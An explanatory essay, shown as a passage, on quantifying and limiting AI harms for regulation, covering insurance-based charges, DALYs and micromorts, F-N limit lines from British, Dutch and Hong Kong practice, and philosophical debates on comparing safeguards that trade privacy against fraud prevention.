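- standard tables for autonomy and reach, which any trained assessor would apply in the same way and which would serve as a floor
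- publication of both the laboratory's own ECAR and the standard one, so that outsiders can see the gap
- outside audits, with penalties for serious misreporting

If a laboratory reported an ECAR of 2 × 10²⁵ and the tables gave 4 × 10²⁵, a floor at the banks' 72.5% would raise its figure to 2.9 × 10²⁵. The testing requirement would be harder to protect. The developer of the research agent could reach 1,000 weighted hours if its own staff tested the agent for another 1,374 hours, whatever they found. Mehta suggests giving less credit for hours that repeat earlier tests, and says that a heavily tested model isn't always safer.

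A floor also can't correct a standard method that measures the wrong thing. Banking Dive reports that even in banking, where every loss is in money, Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation chairman Travis Hill doubts that a complex standard formula can measure operational risk accurately. If the tables for autonomy and reach don't track harm, every laboratory's figures will be consistent, but the charge still won't be proportional to risk.

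### Charging only for what courts award

A regulator could instead let courts value the harm. If developers bought insurance against the damages, the premiums would be the charge. This may be the strongest case for a proportional charge, because expected damages are on a ratio scale. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of owing $2 billion, the insurer's expected payment is $20 million a year. If the chance doubles, so does the expected payment. The insurer also loses its own money if it sets the premium too low.

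Insurance can make developers careless, because someone else pays for their accidents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers can more than offset this by inspecting their customers, making them pay part of each loss, and refusing to cover reckless ones. He favours compulsory cover for catastrophes, preferably from a specialised mutual insurer owned jointly by the developers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, though he also describes many cases in which insurers failed to reduce harm.

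A premium is proportional to the damages a developer expects to pay, which can cover very different shares of different harms. Suppose a model causes $100 million of fraud and $100 million worth of harm through political manipulation. If fraud victims recover half their losses and manipulation victims recover 1%, the developer pays $50 million for the fraud and $1 million for the manipulation. It then has 50 times as much financial reason to prevent the fraud, even though someone has judged the two harms equal.

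Some claims fail even when the victim and the loss are obvious. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that a victim may struggle to prove that a developer should have foreseen what an autonomous agent did. A developer might also argue that a user who got around its safeguards broke the chain of causation. The paper would limit that defence to sophisticated attacks, since otherwise a developer could build weak safeguards and blame whoever defeated them.

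Insurers are also reluctant to cover AI. They are increasingly asking US state regulators to approve standard AI exclusions in business liability policies, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Separate AI liability policies exist, but PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports limits of $2 million to $50 million. Trout adds that ordinary policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Premiums on ordinary policies therefore don't reflect the risk of several of the disasters that AI rules are meant to prevent.

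### When the damages exceed the developer's assets

If a court orders a company with $5 billion of assets to pay $20 billion, the company goes bankrupt and its victims receive at most 25 cents for each dollar they are owed. They may get much less, since some lenders are paid first and an AI company's assets can be hard to sell. Much of its value may lie in its reputation and staff, which it could lose after a disaster. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. It has no more financial reason to prevent a loss of $20 billion than one of $5 billion.

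Compulsory insurance would raise the limit on what victims can recover but not remove it. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. With that much insurance, a 1% annual chance of a $20 billion disaster and a 1% annual chance of a $2 trillion disaster would each cost the insurer an average of $200 million a year, so the premium would be the same even though the second risk is 100 times as large.

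*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests ways to raise more money for compensation. Insurers could sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their investment if a disaster happens. The rest of the industry could also be required to pay whatever a bankrupt developer still owed. More victims would receive compensation, but careful developers would pay for a reckless one unless each developer's contribution reflected its own risk. Developers would at least have a reason to watch one another.

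Trout suggests that the government could charge developers a premium based on their risk of causing disasters that no private insurer could cover. For human extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate, he describes this as in effect a tax on the danger a developer imposes on others, with the proceeds going to safety work. Such a tax could keep rising with the expected harm, even beyond what a company's assets and insurance could cover. But no court would have put a figure on the harm, so the government would have to decide how many dollars to charge for each expected death.

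## Can deaths or lost years of healthy life replace money?

A regulator that would rather not put a price on a death could measure harm in deaths or in years of healthy life lost. Health officials and railways already use such units to compare very different diseases and accidents. An AI regulator could use either unit to add the harm from a gas leak to the harm from a bus crash, though including the harm from a bank fraud would be harder.

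### One accident in three units

Suppose an AI system controls the chlorine at a water-treatment plant, and 10,000 people live close enough to breathe the gas if it escapes. Each year there is a 2% chance that the system releases the gas by mistake. A release would kill 50 residents and leave another 200 with permanent lung damage.

The expected number of deaths is 0.02 × 50, or an average of one a year, although nobody dies in 49 years out of 50.

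A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. If a plant causes one expected death a year among 10,000 residents who share the risk equally, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from it, or 100 micromorts a year. If the same risk were spread equally over a million residents, each would face one micromort a year. Both cases total one expected death, or a million micromorts, but micromorts per person also show how concentrated the risk is. A regulator might tolerate one micromort a year per resident but object to 100.

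Neither unit registers the lung damage. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which stands for one lost year of healthy life, includes both deaths and injuries:

$$\text{DALYs} = \text{years of life lost} + (\text{years lived with disability} \times \text{disability weight})$$

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition as bad as death. If the 50 people who die would otherwise have lived another 40 years on average, they lose 2,000 years of life in total. If the 200 injured people live for another 30 years with a weight of 0.2, roughly the figure for moderate chronic lung disease, their injuries add 200 × 30 × 0.2, or 1,200 years. A release therefore causes a loss of 3,200 DALYs, and a 2% annual chance of one gives an expected loss of 64 DALYs a year.

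If a new alarm prevented all the lung damage but none of the deaths, expected fatalities would stay at one a year and micromorts at 100 per resident, so the alarm would look worthless by both measures. But the yearly harm in DALYs would fall from 64 to 40.

### How a disability gets its weight

The best-known weights come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the health lost to different diseases and injuries. Since its 2010 edition, the study has based these weights on surveys of the public. Interviewers describe two people with different health problems and ask which one is healthier. A statistical model uses thousands of these answers to place every condition on a single scale of severity. The more respondents agree on who is healthier, the further apart the model places the two conditions.

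The comparisons fix the distances between conditions but not where full health and death lie, so some respondents also compare health programmes. One programme might prevent 1,000 rapid deaths and the other 5,000 cases of a lifelong illness. Someone who considers them equally good implicitly gives the illness a weight of 0.2. These answers put the conditions on a ratio scale, so it makes sense to add up years.

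The weights depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how they describe a condition. Panels of health workers gave blindness a weight of about 0.6 in the 1990s, but it has been about 0.19 since the public surveys. An AI accident that blinded 100 people for 40 years each would count as 2,400 DALYs at the old weight and about 760 at the new one. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from about 0.03 to 0.2 in a later edition, after researchers rewrote the description.

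### Whose years count?

Counting deaths gives the same weight to the death of a child and the death of a ninety-year-old, while counting lost life years gives more weight to the child's, so the choice of measure can reverse a regulator's priorities. Suppose one AI system makes a dosing error in a care home and kills ten residents who had an average of four years left to live. Another crashes a school bus and kills three children who each had 80 years left. The first system causes more deaths, but the second causes the loss of 240 life years, compared with 40 for the first.

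| Accident | Deaths | Life years lost | Life years lost, discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care home | 10 | 40 | 38 |
| School bus | 3 | 240 | 91 |

The care home accident is more than three times as bad as the bus crash if we count deaths, but the bus crash is six times as bad if we count life years. People who favour life years argue that the children lost far more, and that everyone should have a chance to grow old. Those who prefer to count deaths reply that a ninety-year-old's remaining life matters to her as much as anyone else's matters to them.

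The last column gives less weight to years further in the future, as economists do with money. At 3% a year, 80 years shrink to about 30. Early editions of the Global Burden of Disease study discounted in this way, and also gave extra weight to years of young adulthood, partly because young adults support children and older relatives. Critics objected that weighting by age valued people for their usefulness, and that a healthy year isn't worth less for coming later. The 2010 edition dropped both adjustments. An AI regulator that adopted DALYs would have to make the same choices, and discounting alone cuts the ratio between the accidents in the table from 6 to about 2.4.

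The most serious objection is that counting healthy years gives less value to saving people who are already disabled. If blindness has a weight of 0.6, saving a blind person who will live another 40 years preserves only 16 healthy years, while saving a sighted person with the same life expectancy preserves 40. A regulator trying to save as many healthy years as possible would protect the sighted person first. In the 1990s, the study's designers asked health workers how many people with a given disability they would have to keep alive to match saving 1,000 healthy people. US law now restricts the use of measures that treat a disabled person's life as worth less in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people.

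Defenders of the weights reply that the weights measure loss of health, not a person's worth. If blindness had a weight of zero, preventing it would count as no benefit. But many disabled people rate their own lives much more highly than outsiders expect, which makes surveys of the general public a doubtful basis for the weights. A regulator could avoid the worst result by counting every year of life saved in full, whoever lives it, and using disability weights only for new injuries. The 50 deaths at the chlorine plant would then count as 2,000 lost years whether or not any of the victims already had a disability.

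### The railways' simpler scale

European rail law uses a much cruder conversion that counts a serious injury as 0.1 of a death. An injury is serious if it keeps someone in hospital for more than 24 hours. On this scale, the chlorine release would count as 50 + (200 × 0.1), or 70 weighted deaths, and the yearly risk would be 1.4 weighted deaths. Regulators divide each country's total by the distance its trains travel and compare the result with a target. They keep separate figures for groups such as passengers, staff and people at level crossings.

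Britain's rail industry has traditionally counted injuries as fractions of a death. A major injury counts as 0.1, and lesser injuries as 0.005 or 0.001. The scale also covers shock, so a driver whose train hits someone can count as 0.005.

Railways can apply the weights in European rail law soon after an accident and in the same way everywhere, because they don't need to know the victims' ages or how long their injuries will last. But very different injuries count the same. If someone lives for 40 years with a severe brain injury, which has a disability weight of about 0.64, the loss is about 26 DALYs, or nearly two-thirds of the loss from a death that takes away 40 years of life. The law counts that injury as a tenth of a death, the same as a broken leg that needs two nights in hospital.

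Even on the railways, the scale covers only some losses. Countries report the cost of delays, damaged trains and pollution separately, in money. The scale works well for its purpose because the people who set it were comparing accidents that hurt people in similar ways.

### AI risk models with a single unit

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates, in deaths, how much AI could add to the danger of a biological attack. It considers attacks in which one person or a very small group makes a virus that starts an epidemic. Its model combines six estimates: how many people have various levels of training, what share could make a virus, how many of them would be stopped, how many would try, how likely the virus is to spread, and how many people an epidemic would kill.

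Righetti then models an AI that could help plan an attack and also raise the share of science graduates able to make an influenza virus by ten percentage points. Without safeguards, the number of people capable of an attack would rise from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. He estimates that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year (90% range 146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the model gave a median increase from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year.

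These central figures appear to be medians of the simulated results, so they understate expected fatalities. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths, Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic, already implies 3,750 expected deaths a year. The average is higher than the median because a few simulated outcomes are extremely bad. A regulator adding this risk to others would need the averages, since medians don't add up correctly.

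The headline figures also leave out illness, lost schooling and economic damage. To compare the deaths with thresholds in money, Righetti multiplies the 12,000 extra deaths by $8.75 million each and gets about $100 billion. A conversion to life years would depend on how much longer the virus's victims would otherwise have lived. The 12,000 deaths would mean 120,000 lost years if the victims had ten years left on average, and 480,000 if they had 40.

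Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, measure in dollars the damage from malicious programs that spread from computer to computer and destroy data. They estimate how many attackers could build such a worm, how many would want to, and how much damage it would do. They estimate that two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1 billion and about $10 billion respectively.

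In Halstead and Righetti's AI scenario, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could find the rare kind of software flaw that such worms need with three months' work. This would raise the expected damage from the first major worm attack by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey behind the model. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. They answered before Anthropic developed its Claude Mythos model, and Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look too late.

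*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different attacks. Each multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. In a model of ransomware attacks on small companies, the starting estimate is ten criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. If about 10% of the attempts succeed, there are about 200 successful attacks a year, which the model multiplies by the average damage in dollars.

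In seven of the nine models, AI systems from late 2025 increased the expected damage. But human experts estimated AI's effect for only one model, and language models simulating experts produced the estimates for the rest. Where both made estimates, the humans expected a much larger increase, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

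They also acknowledge that cyberattacks can cause psychological harm, injury and death, but count only economic damage "for simplicity". The baseline figures have the same gap. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reaches its total of about $500 billion a year by adding $200 billion taken from individuals, $200 billion in losses and repairs at businesses, and $100 billion in extra security spending. It leaves out deaths and lost quality of life, for example when an attack disrupts a hospital, because these are harder to estimate.

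These gaps may not matter much to a developer checking whether a new safeguard reduces cyber risk. But a regulator comparing a computer worm with an epidemic would have two incomplete totals in different units.

### Harms that leave nobody ill

Deaths and DALYs suit AI harms that act directly on people's bodies, such as biological attacks, crashes and medical errors. DALYs can also measure psychological harm that a doctor could diagnose. If a chatbot caused 10,000 people to suffer six months of moderate depression, which has a disability weight of about 0.4, the loss would be about 2,000 DALYs, the same as for the 50 deaths at the chlorine plant. Measured in expected deaths, the loss would be zero unless some of those people died.

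Deaths or lost years of healthy life can measure other harms only if someone assumes how those harms affect health. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* describes a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid as one that leaves about 100 million people without electricity for roughly a week. If one person died for every million person-days without power, the blackout would kill about 700 people, but the true rate would depend on the weather and on how long hospital generators lasted.

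This approach could count even stolen money as deaths, because poverty shortens lives. If every $100 million of lost income led to one extra death, $4 billion of cyber damage would count as 40 deaths. But this conversion brings back an exchange rate between money and lives, and it leaves out everything else people wanted the money for.

Assumed health effects are a particularly poor measure of lost privacy. Suppose a breach exposes the medical records of a million people, and each has a week of mild anxiety with a disability weight of 0.03. The total is about 580 DALYs, equivalent to roughly 14 deaths that each take away 40 years of healthy life. If the company hides the breach, the victims lose just as much privacy but feel no anxiety, so a regulator using DALYs would count zero harm and credit the company for hiding it.

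Counting deaths or lost years of healthy life can also miss the harm of discrimination. A hiring system might reject a qualified applicant because of her ethnicity. If she becomes depressed, the illness counts, but if she stays healthy and finds another job, the health total shows no harm. Raman and colleagues include discrimination, inequality and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms" among the harms that could make an AI risk intolerable.

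Political power is the furthest from what these units measure. A government could use AI surveillance to find its opponents and cancel elections without killing or injuring anyone. If it also improved the hospitals, the country's yearly total of DALYs would fall.

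## How do limits on accidents that kill many people work?

The chlorine plant has a 2% chance each year of killing 50 of its 10,000 neighbours. A fleet of AI-driven lorries that killed one of those neighbours every year would be just as dangerous to each of them. In both cases the individual risk, one person's yearly chance of dying, is 1 in 10,000. The plant's societal risk, the chance that a single event kills many people, is much higher because the lorries never kill 50 people at once.

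Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has a limit for each kind of risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the limit on individual risk for members of the public at 1 in 10,000 a year. The limit on societal risk is a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. The chlorine plant just meets the individual limit, but its societal risk is 100 times the limit.

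### From a list of accidents to a curve

Regulators often show societal risk on an F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Suppose a chemical plant could have four kinds of accident.

| Accident | Deaths | Times in a million years | Times in a million years that at least this many people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 2 | 2,000 | 2,620 |
| Explosion | 10 | 500 | 620 |
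| Small gas cloud | 50 | 100 | 120 |
| Large gas cloud | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |

The last column adds up the frequencies from the bottom. The explosion and both gas clouds kill at least 10 people, for example, so the figure for 10 deaths is 500 + 100 + 20, or 620. Plotting the last column against the number of deaths gives the F-N curve, which falls in steps from left to right.

A regulator can then draw a limit line and require the whole curve to stay on or below it. The usual formula is

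$$F(N) = \frac{C}{N^a}$$

Here *C* is the highest frequency allowed for accidents that kill at least one person, and *a* determines how quickly the limit tightens as deaths increase. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the limit is a straight line with slope −*a*.

HSE's limit of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year is a single point, so extending it to other numbers of deaths means choosing a slope. With a slope of 1, *C* is 50/5,000, or 0.01. With a slope of 2, it is 50²/5,000, or 0.5. The next table compares the chemical works with both lines, in times per million years.

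| Deaths | Chemical works | Limit with slope 1 | Limit with slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 2,620 | 5,000 | 125,000 |
| 10 or more | 620 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 50 or more | 120 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 or more | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |

At 1,000 deaths, the slope 1 line allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, and the slope 2 line allows 1 in 2 million. The works fails both limits because of the large gas cloud. Its owner would have to halve the frequency of that accident to meet the slope 1 limit and cut it by a factor of 40 to meet the slope 2 limit. Below 50 deaths, however, slope 2 is more lenient, and would allow an accident that kills two people to happen once every eight years.

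TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter from an engineering textbook, describes a limit line with slope 1 as risk neutral, because an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With slope 2, it must be a hundred times rarer. People who favour the steeper line think a thousand deaths in one explosion are worse than a thousand separate road deaths, perhaps because the explosion also destroys a community.

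A slope of 2 implies extreme aversion to large accidents. In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj, an engineering consultant, shows that this slope amounts to multiplying the weight of each death by the number of people who die in the same accident. If a lone death counts as 7 million Swiss francs, each death in an accident that kills 1,000 counts as 7 billion, and the whole accident counts as 7 trillion, more than 7% of the world's yearly output. Høj recommends estimating the indirect damage from large accidents instead of relying on the slope to account for it.

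### British, Dutch and Hong Kong limits

Limit lines are usually traced to F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority. In 1967 he plotted the probability of reactor accidents against the amount of radioactive iodine they would release, and proposed that larger releases be required to be less likely. Regulators later replaced iodine releases with deaths on the horizontal axis, which let them apply the idea to chemical plants and other hazards.

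HSE based its limit on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. The limit therefore reflects one political judgement, and HSE warns that it may not suit very different accidents, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

The Dutch and Hong Kong limits are much stricter.

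| Place | Slope | 10 or more deaths | 50 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1 (assumed) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hong Kong | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Netherlands, before 2024 | 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 1 billion |

Hong Kong also has a vertical cut-off. According to its Planning Department, accidents that kill more than 1,000 people are unacceptable unless they are expected less than once in a billion years. Risks below a second, lower line are low enough to accept without further reductions.

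None of these lines has worked as a rigid legal limit. HSE calls its figures guidelines, and its *Reducing risks, protecting people* web page, updated in July 2024, says inspectors still use the approach. But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, said that HSE did not force sites to reduce purely societal risks. By the late 2000s, official estimates put about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites over the limit. In Hong Kong, a government committee uses the lines as guidelines when it considers hazardous sites and new buildings near them.

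The Dutch line was only an "orienting value", according to the Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's guide for local officials, *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020). An evaluation had found that politicians and residents found the curve hard to understand. Since January 2024, Dutch law has instead used zones around hazardous sites, covering the areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Local authorities must still consider the chance of an accident that kills ten or more people, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), but they no longer have to calculate the curve.

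*Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* (2026), a draft decree from the Dutch infrastructure ministry (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat), gives a practical reason for preferring zones: some useful precautions, such as turning a building so that its escape routes face away from the hazard, had no effect on the calculated curve. The Netherlands has kept its limit on individual risk of 1 in a million a year.

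### Two failures that become a pass

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions.

These limits can be unreasonable because the result depends only on the point where a system's curve is highest relative to the line. Høj compares two systems that just meet a line with a slope of 1 and *C* at 0.01. The first has one kind of accident, so its curve touches the line once. The second has many kinds, and its curve touches the line at every number of deaths up to 1,000. F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. An accident that kills three people counts once in each of F(1), F(2) and F(3), so the sum of F(N) over every N is the expected number of deaths a year. That sum is 0.01 for the first system and 0.075 for the second, yet both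 are equally acceptable under the limit.

In *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, Evans and Høj (2023) illustrate the inconsistency with a limit of 1/N. One system kills 10 people once every ten years on average, and another kills 100 people once a century. Each exactly meets the limit. If an inspector judges them as a single system and doubles the limit to 2/N because there are two, the pair should exactly meet the new limit, but its frequencies are well below it.

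| Deaths | Combined frequency per year | Doubled limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| 100 or more | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If both accidents became 50% more frequent, each system would fail when judged separately, but the pair would still pass when judged together, with 0.165 against a limit of 0.2 and 0.015 against a limit of 0.02. An owner could therefore make two intolerable systems count as tolerable by declaring them a single system.

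Evans and Verlander would instead minimise average harm. If one system causes an average of one death a year and another causes two, together they cause an average of three, however the owner groups them. A regulator could still give extra weight to large accidents, but would have to state the weight openly.

HSE accepts that F-N curves have drawbacks but calls them helpful "in the absence of much else" if used sensibly. A regulator can also prevent the merging of systems on paper by deciding in advance what counts as one system. An unweighted average can hide catastrophes, since a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a million people counts the same as a road junction where one person dies every year. Both average one death a year.

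In the withdrawn guidance, HSE later told inspectors to rely on expected deaths, because research had questioned the formulas for giving large accidents extra weight. Evans and Verlander's objection seems decisive against using a limit line to choose between two systems. It matters less if a regulator only uses the line to identify systems that need a closer look.

### A limit for each model, company or sector?

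Proposals for AI rarely include a full limit line. Koessler and colleagues suggest risk thresholds made of one or more pairs of likelihood and severity. Several pairs with severity measured in deaths would be points on an F-N limit line. But Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are too unreliable for such thresholds to determine decisions on their own. Ziosi and colleagues report that, in practice, developers mostly look at what a model can do, or at how much risk it adds to a baseline that differs from company to company.

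At the 2025 AI Action Summit, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute asked experts whether AI could have numerical limits like those in aviation and nuclear power. The experts pointed out that AI systems are new, change constantly and have many uses, so there is little past data. Others at the meeting replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it.

Even with good estimates, a regulator would have to decide what each limit applies to. HSE applies its limit to a "single major industrial activity", such as all of one company's chemical units on a site, or an entire pipeline, so a company with ten storage tanks can't claim a separate limit for each. The Dutch calculated the risk from transporting dangerous goods for each kilometre of a route, so a longer route could carry more risk in total. For aviation, Koessler and colleagues cite a US limit of one catastrophic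 failure per billion flight-hours, under which the total risk grows as people fly more.

AI models have no site boundary. Suppose a regulator allowed each model a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of killing 1,000 or more people, the limit given by the British line with slope 1. A developer that replaced one general model with ten specialised versions would get ten limits, which together would allow a chance of about 1 in 10,000 a year. A limit for each company would prevent this unless the company created subsidiaries, but the total allowed chance would still grow with the number of companies.

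Only a limit for the whole sector caps the total, and the regulator then has to divide it up. TU Delft describes how the Dutch line can be derived from a national limit. The limit applies to expected deaths plus three standard deviations, and for industrial sites the total may not exceed 3 deaths a year. Expected deaths are small enough to ignore here, so the standard deviation can be at most 1. If 1,000 independent sites each have a yearly chance *p* of killing *N* people, the variance is about 1,000 × *p* × *N*². Keeping this at or below 1 requires

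$$p \le \frac{0.001}{N^2}$$

This is the Dutch limit line, with its slope of 2. With 10,000 sites, each site's limit would be ten times stricter.

The derivation depends on the sites failing independently, which is doubtful for AI models that share training data or safeguards. If one cause made all 1,000 sites fail together, the variance would be *p* × (1,000 × *N*)², and the limit on *p* would be a thousand times stricter. An AI regulator would do better to limit the sector's total and give each company a share, counting its subsidiaries and all versions of its models together. It would also have to cut the shares as new companies entered the sector.

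The regulator would also have to define what counts as a single accident. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that a faulty update to a medical chatbot kills 500 people, one at a time, in different cities. This could count as one accident with 500 deaths or as 500 accidents with one death each. On the British line with slope 1, the frequency is five times the limit either way. With slope 2, it is 50 times the limit if the deaths count as one accident, but well below the limit if they count separately. A steep line therefore gives developers a strong reason to argue that deaths with the same cause were unrelated.

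### Extending the line to millions of deaths

With a slope of 1, the British line would allow an accident that kills a million people at most once every 100 million years. With a slope of 2, the limit would be once every 2 trillion years. No test or historical record could show that an AI model meets either limit.

Existing risks would exceed these limits too. Righetti's central estimate is that an epidemic started by a small group would kill 2.5 million people. For an event that deadly, slope 1 allows a yearly chance of 1 in 250 million. He puts the chance at 0.15% even before the AI system in his model makes attacks easier, about 375,000 times the limit. A regulator could apply the limit only to the risk that AI adds, but his estimates are far too uncertain to reveal an increase of 1 in 250 million.

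Applying Hong Kong's cut-off to AI would avoid extending the line to higher death tolls, but it would require a model to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance per year of killing more than 1,000 people. In practice, that would probably ban any model that could help someone plan a biological attack.

Limit lines are better suited to AI systems that run chemical plants or trains, where accidents might kill tens or hundreds of people and engineers have some data on failures. For an epidemic, choosing a tolerable probability directly would be more honest than calculating one from a decision about Canvey Island.

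A regulator could also draw a separate line for financial losses. If it allowed losses of $1 billion or more at 1 in 5,000 a year, the same frequency as for 50 deaths, the two lines would imply a value of $20 million per death. If the line for deaths had a slope of 1 and the line for money a slope of 2, that value would change with the size of the disaster. At 1 in 500,000 a year, the limits would be 5,000 deaths and $10 billion, or only $2 million per death.

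## How can safeguards be compared when they trade one harm for another?

A limit on deaths or on financial losses covers one kind of harm, but a safeguard can reduce one kind and increase another. Suppose an AI company has 50 million users. Some of them use its model to plan fraud and computer break-ins, which cost their victims $1 billion a year. The company can afford one of two safeguards.

Safeguard P stores users' conversations for a year, so that software can spot a criminal who splits a request for help with an attack into small, harmless-looking pieces. It would cut the damage to $200 million, but the company would hold the private conversations of 40 million people. The other 10 million users are business customers whose contracts forbid storage. Safeguard Q checks each conversation as it happens and deletes it unless the check raises an alarm. It would miss attacks requested in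 pieces over time, leaving $500 million of damage. Because of false alarms, the company would also store conversations from 15 million people.

P therefore prevents $300 million more damage than Q, and Q protects the privacy of 25 million more people.

Some conflicts between safeguards are easier to resolve because both harms can be measured in dollars. If the company made its model refuse questions about software flaws, it would hinder attackers but also the people who look for flaws to fix them. Suppose refusals prevented $60 million of damage from attacks each year but caused $80 million by delaying repairs. The refusals would do more harm than good. Better estimates might change the answer, but nobody would have to decide how much money privacy is worth.

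### No common unit, or no ranking?

People often call values such as privacy and safety incommensurable, a word with several meanings. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) calls values incommensurable if no common unit measures them both, and calls two things incomparable if no ranking holds between them. Values without a common unit can still be ranked. For example, storing 40 million people's conversations to prevent the theft of one bicycle would plainly be wrong, although nobody has a unit for both privacy and bicycles.

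A general ranking of values wouldn't settle the choice between P and Q either. Most people would say human life matters more than good food. But Chang describes an emergency doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day and instead works 16, partly so that she can enjoy her meals. She hasn't made a mistake about the value of life. Similarly, someone who thinks safety generally matters more than privacy could still prefer Q.

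"Incommensurable" can also mean that a gain in one value can't make up for a loss in another. If the company leaks a user's messages about her illness, a stranger's escape from fraud doesn't compensate her. This may be a good reason for regret, but it doesn't show that the options can't be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of choosing two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate. You can miss the chocolate even if you clearly prefer the vanilla.

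### The small-improvement argument

A regulator who can't decide between P and Q might call them equally good and toss a coin. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, examines an argument that they may not be equal. Applied to the two safeguards, it has four steps:

1. Neither P nor Q is better overall.
2. A new version, P+, is the same as P except that it prevents one more $1,000 fraud a year. P+ is better than P.
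3. P+ is not better than Q.
4. Therefore P and Q are not equally good. If they were, anything better than P would also be better than Q.

The third step is plausible because someone who can't decide whether $300 million of damage is worse than the loss of 25 million people's privacy is unlikely to be swayed by another $1,000 of damage.

Chang argues that two options can be unequal without either being better, so difficulty comparing two safeguards may not be due to ignorance. You can taste coffee and tea and know everything relevant to which you like more, yet find that neither tastes better and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't beat the coffee, as it would if the two were equal. Similarly, a hiring committee could study all the work of two philosophers and conclude that neither is more talented. The committee would have positive evidence for this, not just a lack of evidence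 that one is better.

The reply works well for tea but is less convincing for real safeguards. Nobody can forecast misuse accurately, so ignorance may explain much of the hesitation. However, the figures for P and Q are assumed to be certain, and many people would still hesitate.

Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. It starts with a P that prevents so little fraud that it is clearly worse than Q, then improves P by $1,000 at a time until it is clearly better. If no single step can turn a worse option into a better one, P must at some point be neither better nor worse than Q. It can't be equal to Q at that point, because adding $500 would then make it better than Q and removing $500 would make it worse, so a single $1,000 step could turn a worse option into a better one.

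### Parity or vagueness?

If P is neither better than Q, nor worse, nor equally good, the two may be incomparable. Chang thinks they may instead be comparable in another way, which she calls parity. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart can be compared with the last sculptor. If a small change in one respect can't make two artists incomparable, he can also be compared with every other sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par".

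Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable with". Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a single grain is a heap.

Derek Parfit proposed instead that some comparisons are inherently imprecise. A novelist and a poet may be roughly equal candidates for a prize, and a slightly better poet may still be roughly equal to the novelist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit thought this imprecision wasn't caused by vague words and would remain even if we knew all the facts.

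John Broome does attribute the lack of a definite answer to vagueness. In one of his examples, a government must choose between preserving a rainforest and exploiting it. Exploitation is better if the economic benefits are enormous and worse if they are tiny, and in between there may be a zone with no definite answer. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, Broome (1997) argues that if it were definite that neither option is better in that zone, the zone would need perfectly sharp edges. One extra dollar of timber could then take exploitation from "not better" to "better", which is hard to believe.

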